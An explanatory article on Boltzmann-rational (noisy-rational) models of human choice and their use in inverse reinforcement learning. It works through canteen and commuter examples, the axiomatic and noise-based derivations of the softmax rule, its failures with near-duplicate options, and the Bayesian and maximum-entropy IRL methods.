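# Boltzmann-rational models of human choice and the ambiguity between noise and preference

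## Inferring what people want from choices that contain mistakes

A Boltzmann-rational model of human choice describes a person who picks better options more often than worse ones but does not always pick the best. The probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value to the person, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably they pick the better option. Many papers call the same model "noisy-rational". Economists and psychologists use it to predict choices from values, while machine learning researchers mostly use it to infer values from choices.

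The backward problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL system takes a record of a person's behaviour and returns a reward function, a numerical description of what that person, called the demonstrator, wanted. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early application in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

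Unlike expert pilots, most people make many mistakes in most of what they do, so a record of their behaviour reflects both their preferences and their mistakes. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system has to separate the two before it can act on anyone's behalf.

### States, actions, rewards and values

IRL uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions, illustrated here with a commuter driving home. The state is the commuter's situation, such as being at a certain junction at six o'clock. The actions available there are joining the motorway and taking the back road. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state, in this case minus the number of minutes the next stretch takes. A policy gives the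 probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of taking the back road at this junction.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. The value Q of an action adds everything up. It is the reward the action brings at once plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards:

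Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Suppose the motorway takes 5 minutes to reach and then has a 30-minute queue, while the back road takes 15 slow minutes followed by 10 clear ones. The motorway looks better on the first stretch alone, at −5 against −15. With γ = 0.9, however, the back road is better, because its Q is −15 − 9 = −24 and the motorway's is −5 − 27 = −32. With γ = 0.4, the motorway is better, at −17 against −19. Two people who dislike traffic equally can therefore take different roads, and an observer who assumes the wrong γ will misjudge what one of them wants.

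An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding such a policy given a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward from behaviour.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour

A system could learn directly which action the demonstrator takes in each state, without inferring a reward. Gammelli and colleagues call this behaviour cloning and describe it as simple and widely used. Its main weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the system into a state slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is worse, and this continues until it reaches a state the demonstrator never visited. Engineers can partly fix this by letting the system act, asking an expert what to do in the states it reached, and retraining on the answers, but this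 requires the expert to remain available.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) uses the game of Go to contrast copying a player's moves with inferring the player's goal. A program that clones a very strong player may reach a losing position unlike any in its training data. If the program has instead inferred that the player wants to win, it can learn by trial and error how to win from there.

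The same issue arises on a larger scale when the environment changes. If roadworks close the back road, a record of the commuter's turns is of little use, but a reward that counts minutes still ranks the remaining routes. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, argue for rewards on this basis, because even a slight change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. Writing the reward by hand is often impractical. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to say exactly how a driver weighs the different things they care about.

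The other large attraction of inferring what people want is that a system can do better than the demonstrator. A system that infers that the commuter wants to be home soon, and has a better map, can take a shortcut the commuter never found. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives a condition that guarantees such an improvement when the learned reward is a weighted sum of known features. The demonstrator has to be far enough from optimal, the error in the learned reward small enough, and the states the learner visits close enough to those an optimal policy would visit. The requirement on reward error is the hardest to meet. If the commuter habitually misses a turn and the system infers that the commuter likes the longer street, it will take the longer street too. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement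 Learning from Observations* (2019) makes a related criticism of popular IRL methods that tolerate occasional lapses. These methods still look for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, which ties their performance to the demonstrator's.

How much this matters depends on why the reward is being inferred. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish using IRL to imitate someone from using it to learn what they want. For imitation, a reward that produces good behaviour is enough, even if it bears no relation to the demonstrator's motives. Learning what someone wants, which is the purpose here, is harder because the reward itself has to be correct.

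### Reasoning backwards from a choice

People often infer what others want from their choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, begin with the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch. If hers is the only box with an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant, but if it is also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

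In the formal version, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis were true, and the prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the choice. Bayes's rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior, or updated probability. In an example from Jern and colleagues, someone picks candy X over candies A and B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, and the chooser favours better candies without being certain to take them. After the choice, the probability that X is worth 2 rises only modestly, from 0.4 to about 0.56. A choice of four candies over one would hardly change the estimate, because people with almost any tastes would make that choice.

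Jern and colleagues also asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices. Students who saw candies ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X, and those who saw electric shocks ranked them by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for X. The Bayesian model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir applied the same reasoning to sequences of actions in IRL, combining prior knowledge with an expert's behaviour to obtain a probability distribution over whole reward functions.

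### What goes wrong if people never slip

Inferring what people want from their choices requires a rule for how likely each choice is, given what the person wants. The simplest rule is that people choose perfectly. Ng and Russell (2000) used this rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they posed the problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. They characterised every reward under which a given policy is optimal and found the set far too large. It includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They proposed heuristics for choosing among these rewards. In the version that Arora and Doshi describe, a linear program maximises the margin by which the observed action beats the next-best one, summed over all states, while keeping the rewards small.

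Suppose a person eats at the same canteen 100 times, choosing between the same two dishes, and has the salad 73 times and the burger 27 times. Each lunch is a single decision, so the value of an action is the value of the meal. If the person prefers the salad and always chooses perfectly, each salad has a probability of 1 and each burger a probability of 0. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these 100 probabilities, so a single burger makes it zero. Bayes's rule then gives the hypothesis that the person prefers the salad a posterior of zero, however high its prior was, and no number of later salads can raise it.

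A preference for the burger is also ruled out, since it gives the 73 salads a probability of zero. The only remaining hypothesis is that the person values the two meals exactly equally, which is a small example of Ng and Russell's degenerate reward. Anyone looking at the record would say the person leans somewhat towards salad, but the assumption of perfect choice rules out that answer.

Ordinary observers do not assume that people always maximise. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues showed 30 people eight pairs of choices that should be equally informative if choosers always maximise. In one kind of pair, someone made the same choice either once or several times, and the repeats add no information if that person never makes mistakes. In all eight pairs, participants on average saw stronger evidence on the side that a model allowing for mistakes predicted.

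Allowing for slips removes the zero probabilities. Suppose an observer believes that the person gets the preferred meal 70% of the time, and starts out undecided about which meal that is. Each salad multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers salad" by 7/3, and each burger divides them by the same amount. With 46 more salads than burgers, the final odds are above 10¹⁶ to 1. The strength of this evidence depends almost entirely on the assumed 70%. An observer who believed that the person gets the *less* preferred meal 70% of the time would become equally sure, from the same 100 lunches, that the person prefers the burger.

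### Four readings of the same 100 lunches

On the first reading, the person mildly prefers the salad and chooses with little noise, but the meals are so close in value that the person still often orders the burger. A small discount on the burger might well change what the person orders. If an automated assistant ordered salad every day instead, it would correct 27 mistakes, each of which left the person barely worse off.

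The person may also like the salad much better but choose carelessly because they are distracted or in a hurry. The assistant would order the same meal as before, but each burger it prevented would now be worth a good deal. Both readings rank the meals the same way but differ in how much better the salad is, which matters when the assistant has to weigh lunch against something else, such as the price or a longer walk.

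On a third reading, the person makes no mistakes. They want salad on some days and a burger on others, perhaps because of the weather or yesterday's dinner. Jern and colleagues list such influences, including a taste for variety and a wish not to waste food, as reasons to treat choices as probabilistic. The noise in the model may be preference that the observer cannot see. If so, an assistant that always ordered salad would order the wrong meal on 27 days out of 100, when the person would have chosen correctly without help.

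Finally, the person may prefer the burger and keep making the same mistake. Say they wrongly believe that the burger queue takes twenty minutes, and order a burger only on the 27 days when they see that nobody is waiting. This is a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction, so recording more lunches does not average it away. The assistant that inferred a preference for salad would now serve the wrong meal 100 times, compared with the 73 times the person chose it.

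Errors of this last kind are common. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite time-inconsistency, loss aversion, forgetfulness and false beliefs, and argue that these errors limit IRL to tasks people find trivial. They define a planner as whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's biases. Each of the four readings is a different pairing of a reward with a planner.

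We cannot tell the pairings apart from the tally of 73 and 27. Each can give the salad a probability of 0.73 at every lunch, so the record is equally likely under each, and by Bayes's rule their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. Other data might help separate them, such as lunches at different prices, a note of the weather, a sign showing the true length of the queue, or the person's own account of what they like. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not determine a unique pairing of reward and planner. The remaining question is which of the four readings we can separate with data, and which we can separate only by adding an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

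## The Boltzmann choice rule and the arguments for it

The observer in the canteen example assumed that the person gets the preferred meal 70% of the time, however strong the preference. The Boltzmann rule makes that percentage depend on how much better the preferred meal is. If R(a) is the value of option a to the person, they choose it with probability

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every option b in the choice set, which contains the options the observer assumes the person is choosing among. Economists call the rule multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers often call it softmax. The name Boltzmann comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy.

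With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in value. If the gap is 1, the person picks the better option 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. The rule therefore predicts the 73 salads in 100 lunches when β × gap is about 1, but we can't separate β from the gap using the tally alone.

The rule also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. At β = 1, someone picks the better of two meals 52% of the time when their values differ by 0.1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. With three meals worth 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Many formulas would behave roughly this way, so the choice of the exponential needs an argument. Researchers have offered several, which differ in where they locate the randomness.

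### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition on choice probabilities. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it, the probability of choosing an option from a set equals the probability of choosing any member of a given subset containing that option when the full set is available, times the probability of choosing the option from the subset alone.

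Suppose the canteen adds soup, and the person now chooses salad 60% of the time, a burger 20% and soup 20%. Salad and burgers together make up 80% of their choices. Under Luce's axiom, they must then choose salad 75% of the time on days without soup, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The odds of salad against a burger are 3 to 1 with or without soup. This property, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is equivalent to Luce's axiom.

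Luce's defence of the axiom began from the idea that people choose in stages, first picking a group of options and then an option within it. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), he accepted that the result of a complex choice probably depends on how the options are grouped at each stage. He argued only that the result of a simple two-stage choice should not depend on the grouping.

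Luce proved that if his choice axiom holds and no choice probability is zero, each option can be assigned a positive number v such that the probability of choosing it is its v divided by the sum of v over all available options. The theorem concerns only observable choice frequencies and doesn't explain why people's choices vary. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that getting from this result to the Boltzmann rule requires the further assumption that v is an exponential function of reward.

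Someone who chose in direct proportion to value, with v = R, would also satisfy Luce's axiom, but their choices could differ from what the Boltzmann rule predicts. Between meals worth 2 and 1, they would take the better one 67% of the time, close to the 73% that the Boltzmann rule predicts at β = 1. Between meals worth 11 and 10, they would take the better one only 52% of the time, while the Boltzmann rule would still predict 73%.

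### Options that seem better on some days than others

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the randomness lies in the person's impressions of the options. Each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person always picks the option with the highest total at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the disturbances follow a normal distribution. If they are instead independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, the result is exactly the Boltzmann rule.

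Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. Suppose each option has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, at an average rate of exp(βR), where R is the option's value, and the person chooses the option whose clock rings first. A clock with twice the rate of another is twice as likely to ring first, so each option's chance of being chosen is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the Boltzmann rule. Taking minus the logarithm of each ringing time and dividing by β gives the option's value plus Gumbel noise, and the earliest clock now has the largest score. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so impressions of an option's value vary less when β is high.

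The proof does not require the disturbance to be an error, so the formula fits both a person who really wants a burger on some days and one who chooses carelessly.

The choice of Gumbel noise is harder to justify. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason for it. The distribution does arise in statistics as a limit for the largest of many independent random quantities. Yellott offers a different kind of reason, using the example of someone who chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models of Thurstone's type, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this.

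Choices between pairs of options hardly distinguish the two models. Luce had already published a table showing that his axiom and Thurstone's normal noise give almost identical predictions for pairs. If both models are scaled to give a 73% chance of choosing the higher-valued option when the gap in value is 1, then for a gap of 2 Luce's gives 88% and Thurstone's 89%. Yellott proved that, for pairs, some noise distributions other than Gumbel match the Boltzmann rule exactly, but that only Gumbel noise matches it when people also choose from sets of three. The economist Daniel McFadden had independently published a similar uniqueness proof in 1974, under somewhat different assumptions.

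### Assuming as little as possible

The rule can also be derived without any theory of what goes on in the person's head. Suppose an observer knows only that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many sets of choice probabilities have that average. The observer picks the set with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Any other set would assume information that the observer does not have.

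Maximising entropy with the average held fixed makes the logarithm of each probability a linear function of reward, so the probability is exponential in reward. ε determines the slope, β. For two meals a distance of 1 apart, β is 0 when the average loss is 0.5, 1 when it is 0.27 and 2 when it is 0.12. Matějka and McKay trace the mathematical link between entropy and this formula to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who used it in 1957 to reinterpret statistical mechanics.

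On this account, the randomness reflects the observer's ignorance, and the person might be choosing by a fixed rule that the observer has not worked out. Proponents connect this argument with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, but the connection is loose. A literal satisficer would take the first acceptable meal, show no preference between two acceptable ones and never choose an unacceptable one. Such a person can get the same average reward as a Boltzmann chooser while choosing differently.

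### When thinking costs something

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat deciding as work. The person starts with default probabilities p₀, which describe what they would do without thinking, and pays for every departure from them. They choose the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a)R(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

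The first term is expected value, and the second is a penalty on information processing, weighted by 1/β. The solution gives each option a probability proportional to p₀(a) exp(βR(a)). When the weight is very large, β is near zero and the person falls back on the default probabilities p₀. As the weight approaches zero, the person almost always chooses the best option. If p₀ is the same for every option, it cancels out, leaving the ordinary Boltzmann rule.

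If the defaults are unequal, the ordinary rule will mislead an observer. Someone who chooses salad 73% of the time by default, and who values the two meals equally, will still choose salad 73% of the time at any β. An observer using the ordinary rule would infer from this habit that the person prefers salad.

An old difficulty with theories of this kind is that finding the best trade-off between lunch and the effort of choosing it is harder than finding the best lunch. Ortega and Braun reply that the person does not solve this harder problem, but looks at options at random, keeps the best so far and stops when time runs out. In their account, β corresponds to the number of looks. They prove that the gap between the results of such a search and a Boltzmann distribution shrinks exponentially as the number of looks increases. This is less support than it seems, since after enough looks both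 settle on the best option anyway. With two meals, a person who takes one, two or three random looks finds the better one 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the time, whatever the difference in value. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing the better meal depends on that difference.

Matějka and McKay give the cost a more concrete meaning. Their decision maker does not know how good the options are today and can investigate before choosing, at a cost of λ per unit of information. The total cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person has to ask. The best strategy is to ask imperfect questions and accept some mistakes. This again produces exponential probabilities, with β = 1/λ and a weight on each option that reflects how promising it looked beforehand. The weights are equal, and the plain rule holds, when nothing distinguishes the options beforehand. A canteen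 regular who knows that the salad is usually good does not meet that condition. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that the result depends on this measure of the cost of information.

### Pitis's axioms

Luce's axiom does not explain why v should be exponential in reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form by requiring that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of what other options are available. Pitis also requires that better options have higher probabilities of being chosen.

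Put three options on the menu, a, b and c, with a better than b by d₁ and b better than c by d₂. The odds of a against c always equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. If ψ(d) stands for the odds that go with a gap of d, this means

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

Adding gaps multiplies the odds, so if a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 must give 9 to 1 and a gap of 3 must give 27 to 1. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). Luce used the same argument in his 1959 book for a scale of sensation.

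With only two options, there is no third option through which to multiply the odds, so the condition requires only that swapping the options inverts the odds. Any rising S-shaped curve that treats the two options symmetrically satisfies this, including the one from Thurstone's normal noise. Using the exponential for choices between pairs is therefore a convention that the axioms allow but do not require.

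Pitis also asks what a menu is worth to a Boltzmann chooser. Under expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, adding a poor option can lower the menu's value because the agent will sometimes choose it. Pitis avoids this by applying the standard axioms (von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on gambles and a requirement that plans be consistent over time) only to chance events in the environment. Separate axioms for the agent's own random choices require that improving an option never lower the menu's value, and that the probability of choosing an option depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

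Together these make the menu's worth equal to the soft value, V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), and Pitis uses that result to extend the rule to sequences of decisions. At β = 1, two options worth 1 each have a soft value of 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, and losing either one lowers that by 0.69. The soft value exceeds the average value of the chosen option by the entropy of the choice divided by β. Pitis interprets this excess as the value of being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. The axiom about lost value is strong, as Pitis acknowledges, and much of the result depends on it. The axioms also assume that choice is worth something in itself.

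Luce was trying to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis uses these axioms prescriptively, as requirements on how an artificial agent ought to choose. One engineering attraction is that a designer can add or remove actions without recalibrating the relative preferences among the rest. A designer could accept every axiom without learning anything about how people choose.

### Why agreement on the formula says little about people

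Pitis takes the fact that so many derivations lead to the same formula as evidence of its structural importance. This is much weaker evidence about human behaviour, because the derivations share assumptions. Luce's argument and Pitis's both assume IIA, and Gumbel noise is the kind that reproduces IIA in a model of Thurstone's type. The other derivations all use entropy to measure spread or cost, and the logarithm in entropy becomes an exponential when one solves for the probabilities. With normal noise or a different measure of information cost, the Boltzmann rule does not follow in general.

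Derivations that give the same formula for one menu can lead to different predictions when the menu changes. Matějka and McKay construct an example that can be adapted to a canteen. The usual cook makes a bad burger and another, who is seldom on duty, makes a good one, so the customer orders the safe sandwich without asking who is cooking. The canteen then adds a curry that is superb from the usual cook and awful from the other. Now it is worth asking, and the customer orders the burger when the second cook is on duty. Adding the curry therefore increases how often the customer orders the burger, which cannot happen under the plain Boltzmann rule or in any model where people pick the highest of several noisy values.

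People also depart from the rule in choices between pairs. If someone picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, the rule implies that they pick a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices, because the utility gaps add up. This property is called strong transitivity. Suppose a person is evenly split between a salad and a burger, and picks the salad with a free bread roll over the plain salad 99% of the time. The rule then requires them to pick the salad with the roll over the burger 99% of the time, which is implausible because a roll adds so little. Two salads are easier to compare than a salad and a burger, and the rule doesn't account for that difference. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of empirical cases in which strong transitivity fails, and counts Luce's model among those that ignore how differentiated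 the options are.

These limits don't justify a return to assuming perfect choice. Ortega and Braun report that researchers generally accept models with random choice as better accounts of human decisions than deterministic ones. But the derivations cannot establish the exact shape of the choice rule, which determines how strongly an observer should react to each choice. A direct test of IIA would check whether the odds of choosing one option over another change when other options are added or removed. This is simple in principle but takes a great deal of data, as Luce calculated.

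### Near-duplicates

The best-known case against IIA dates from 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book. In the now-standard version, a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour, which the traveller does not care about. Under IIA the odds of train against red bus must stay even, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third, and the train's probability falls from a half to a third. It would be more sensible for the train to keep its half and for each bus to get a quarter.

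In a modern example from Pitis, a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 10/11, about 91%, and the other answer about 9%. The problem doesn't arise in Yellott's coffee and tea example, but only because every drink was multiplied by the same number.

The derivations handle this problem differently. The random-impressions account goes wrong by assuming that disturbances are independent, because a traveller who feels like taking a bus today feels that way about both buses. Matějka and McKay's model avoids the problem. If the traveller knows in advance that the two buses are equally good, even without knowing how good, the best strategy treats them as a single option, and the traveller takes the train as often as if there were only one bus.

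Duplicate options distort how strongly a choice counts as evidence of preferences. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person moving a robot arm chooses among a continuum of paths, many of them nearly alike. If the demonstrated path has many similar paths nearby, the Boltzmann rule divides the probability among them all, so the demonstration looks unlikely even under the correct reward. The robot then learns too little from that demonstration, and it learns too much from one with few similar paths nearby.

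### Grouping similar options

McFadden's nested logit model, from 1978, fixes the rule by sorting the options into groups, or nests. The person chooses a nest and then an option inside it. The choice within nest k follows the ordinary rule, with its own rationality parameter βₖ. The probability of choosing nest k is proportional to exp(μVₖ), where Vₖ is the nest's soft value and μ sets how sensitive people are to differences between nests.

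In the example of the eleven answers, the ten paraphrases form one nest and the different answer is alone in another. The odds of choosing a paraphrase are 10 raised to the power μ/βₖ. If μ equals βₖ, the odds are 10 to 1 and the model is the ordinary Boltzmann rule again. If μ is half of βₖ, the paraphrases get 76%, and if it is a tenth, they get 56%. However, somebody has to decide which options belong together before the model can be used. This is easy for buses and trains, but harder for the paths of a robot arm, which vary continuously and have no obvious boundaries between them.

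### Weighting by similarity

Bobu and colleagues designed their model, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), for such cases. It does without groups and divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)) / (total similarity of a to all the options)

Similarity is highest between options with identical features and falls smoothly as their features diverge. Ten identical paraphrases each have a total similarity ten times that of the lone answer, so each gets a tenth of the weight, and together they get half the probability. The rate at which similarity falls is a parameter that Bobu and colleagues fit automatically to a sample of the options.

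An online experiment tested the model on people using a version of the bus problem. Participants chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Some saw one good route to the left of the obstacle, its mirror image to the right, and a bad route through the obstacle that served as an attention check. Others saw the same picture with two more good routes on the right. Three of the 80 participants failed the check. In the simpler version, 47.5% went left. From that figure, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% will go left when the right side has three routes, while LESS predicts that the share will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

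The result counts against the Boltzmann rule, with a statistically significant difference, and is compatible with LESS. But the study was small. Only 37 people saw the larger set of routes, so the margin of error runs from roughly 25% to 56%, and a good deal of the effect that LESS is supposed to remove could still be present. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

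In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated demonstrations from each model, using eight reward functions and 1,200 sets of demonstrations per model. Inference worked better when the robot assumed whichever model had produced the demonstrations. For demonstrations generated from LESS, LESS still did better when the simulated people also judged similarity by features unknown to the robot. LESS therefore helps only to the extent that people choose as it predicts, and the evidence that they do comes from the study of 37 people.

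The last test used a real robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided it as it carried a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Such an arm can take too many paths to list, so the robot has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 paths up to 1,000, and measured how much the inferred preferences changed from sample to sample. On the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann rule with samples of up to 100 paths, and there was no significant difference with 300 or more. The table task showed a similar trend, but the task of avoiding the person's body did not.

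When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of all twelve people, the result reversed and the Boltzmann rule was the more consistent of the two. Their explanation is that among twelve demonstrations a few are likely to fall in sparse regions, where the Boltzmann rule learns too much, and those few dominate the answer whichever sample the robot draws. An answer that is consistent for this reason can still be wrong. The participants' true rewards were unknown, and they leave open whether the Boltzmann rule might be preferable when there are enough varied demonstrations.

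## Applying the rule to demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback

Unlike choosing lunch, driving home involves a decision at every junction. An observer can apply the Boltzmann rule to each turn or to the whole route, and the two can lead to different conclusions about what the same driver wants.

### Noise on each action

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the rule separately in every state. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. The likelihood of the whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, as it was for the 100 lunches.

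Bayes's rule also needs a prior over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states probably don't matter to the person, and a prior that favours extreme values if the person is probably heading for a goal. With a particular prior of the first kind and a demonstrator known to be optimal, the most probable reward function is the one Ng and Russell's earlier method returns.

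There are too many possible reward functions to check every one, so the program takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward, updates the optimal policy if necessary, and accepts or rejects the change based on how it would affect the posterior probability. The average of the rewards it visits estimates the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a system that is uncertain about the reward minimises its expected regret by following the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward.

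Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where it recovered the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. The demonstrators were two programs, one that had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither chose by the Boltzmann rule, so the method tolerated some mismatch between its assumptions and the demonstrator's behaviour, but the tests did not include human behaviour.

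The paper's posterior formula also contains a slip that matters to anyone implementing it. It treats the denominator of the Boltzmann rule as a constant, but the denominator depends on the reward. Suppose someone picks salad over a burger, and β = 1. If salad is worth 2 and the burger 0, the probability of that choice is 88%. If both are worth 3, it is 50%, so the choice should favour the first hypothesis. Without the denominators, the comparison is between exp(2) ≈ 7 and exp(3) ≈ 20, and the choice appears to favour the hypothesis that the person likes both equally.

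### Noise on whole routes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) treats each whole trajectory, or path, as one option. The alternatives are all the other paths to the same destination, and the probability of each path is proportional to exp(β × its total reward).

Suppose a commuter can drive home by the motorway or by a back road that soon splits into three routes. All four routes are equally good. In the Q* version, the two turns have the same value, so the commuter takes each half the time. In the trajectory version, each route has a probability of 25%, so the commuter takes the motorway 25% of the time and the back road 75%.

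If the commuter takes each turn half the time, an observer using the Q* version concludes that the routes are equally good. With the trajectory version, the observer instead concludes that the commuter prefers the motorway by (log 3)/β, or 1.1 at β = 1, because the commuter takes it as often as the other three routes combined.

Ziebart and colleagues object to the Q* version because it can make the best route less likely than a worse one. If the motorway has a value of 0 and the three back routes have values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, then at β = 1 the Q* version gives the best route a probability of 22% and the motorway, the worst route, 38%. The trajectory version gives them 29% and 18%. But a driver who decides junction by junction might well behave as the Q* version predicts. And if the three back routes are near-duplicates, the trajectory version overcounts them, just as the plain rule overcounts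 the red and blue buses.

### Maximum-entropy IRL as an algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. They require the model's average features to equal the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng had shown that a learner that matches these averages earns as much reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Many probability distributions over paths meet this requirement, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to paths. Their weights include β as a factor, and choices alone can't separate β from the strength of a preference.

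An algorithm finds the weights by correcting them repeatedly. For example, a commuter might have three routes home, with one, two and three traffic lights, and meet an average of 1.5 lights per trip.

1. Start by guessing that lights don't matter, with a weight of 0. All three routes are then equally likely, and the model's average is 2 lights.
2. Subtract the model's average from the commuter's, which gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.
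3. Add some fraction of the difference to the weight. Adding all of it gives −0.5, and the model now predicts an average of 1.68 lights.
4. Repeat. The next weight is −0.68, which predicts 1.58 lights, and the weight eventually settles at about −0.83, where the averages match.

At that point the model gives the three routes probabilities of 62%, 27% and 12%. With more features, the algorithm corrects each weight in the same way. The final weights are also those that make the observed paths most probable. When actions have predictable results, the search can't get stuck on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

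A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm computes the averages in two passes. The first pass works backwards from the destination. For each road segment, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip, and these sums give the probability of each turn. The second pass works forwards from the start to find how often, on average, a driver in the model uses each segment.

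### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues built the method to model real drivers. They collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving around Pittsburgh. They described the more than 300,000 road segments on their map with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, which probably removed some of the least efficient driving along with the recording errors. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

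Each model had to predict the route of a trip from its start and end. One model always predicted the fastest route. Another, maximum-margin planning, looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated routes score higher than all others by a clear margin.

| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
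| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Q* version, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Q* version, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Trajectory version | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The trajectory version's lead over the better form of the Q* version is statistically significant, but it is only about one percentage point of distance matched. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model came from learning drivers' costs at all, rather than from the choice between the two Boltzmann models. The trajectory version also gave the recorded routes probabilities about 2.9 times as high on average. Some of that difference may arise because Ziebart and colleagues simplified training by restricting the trajectory version to a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

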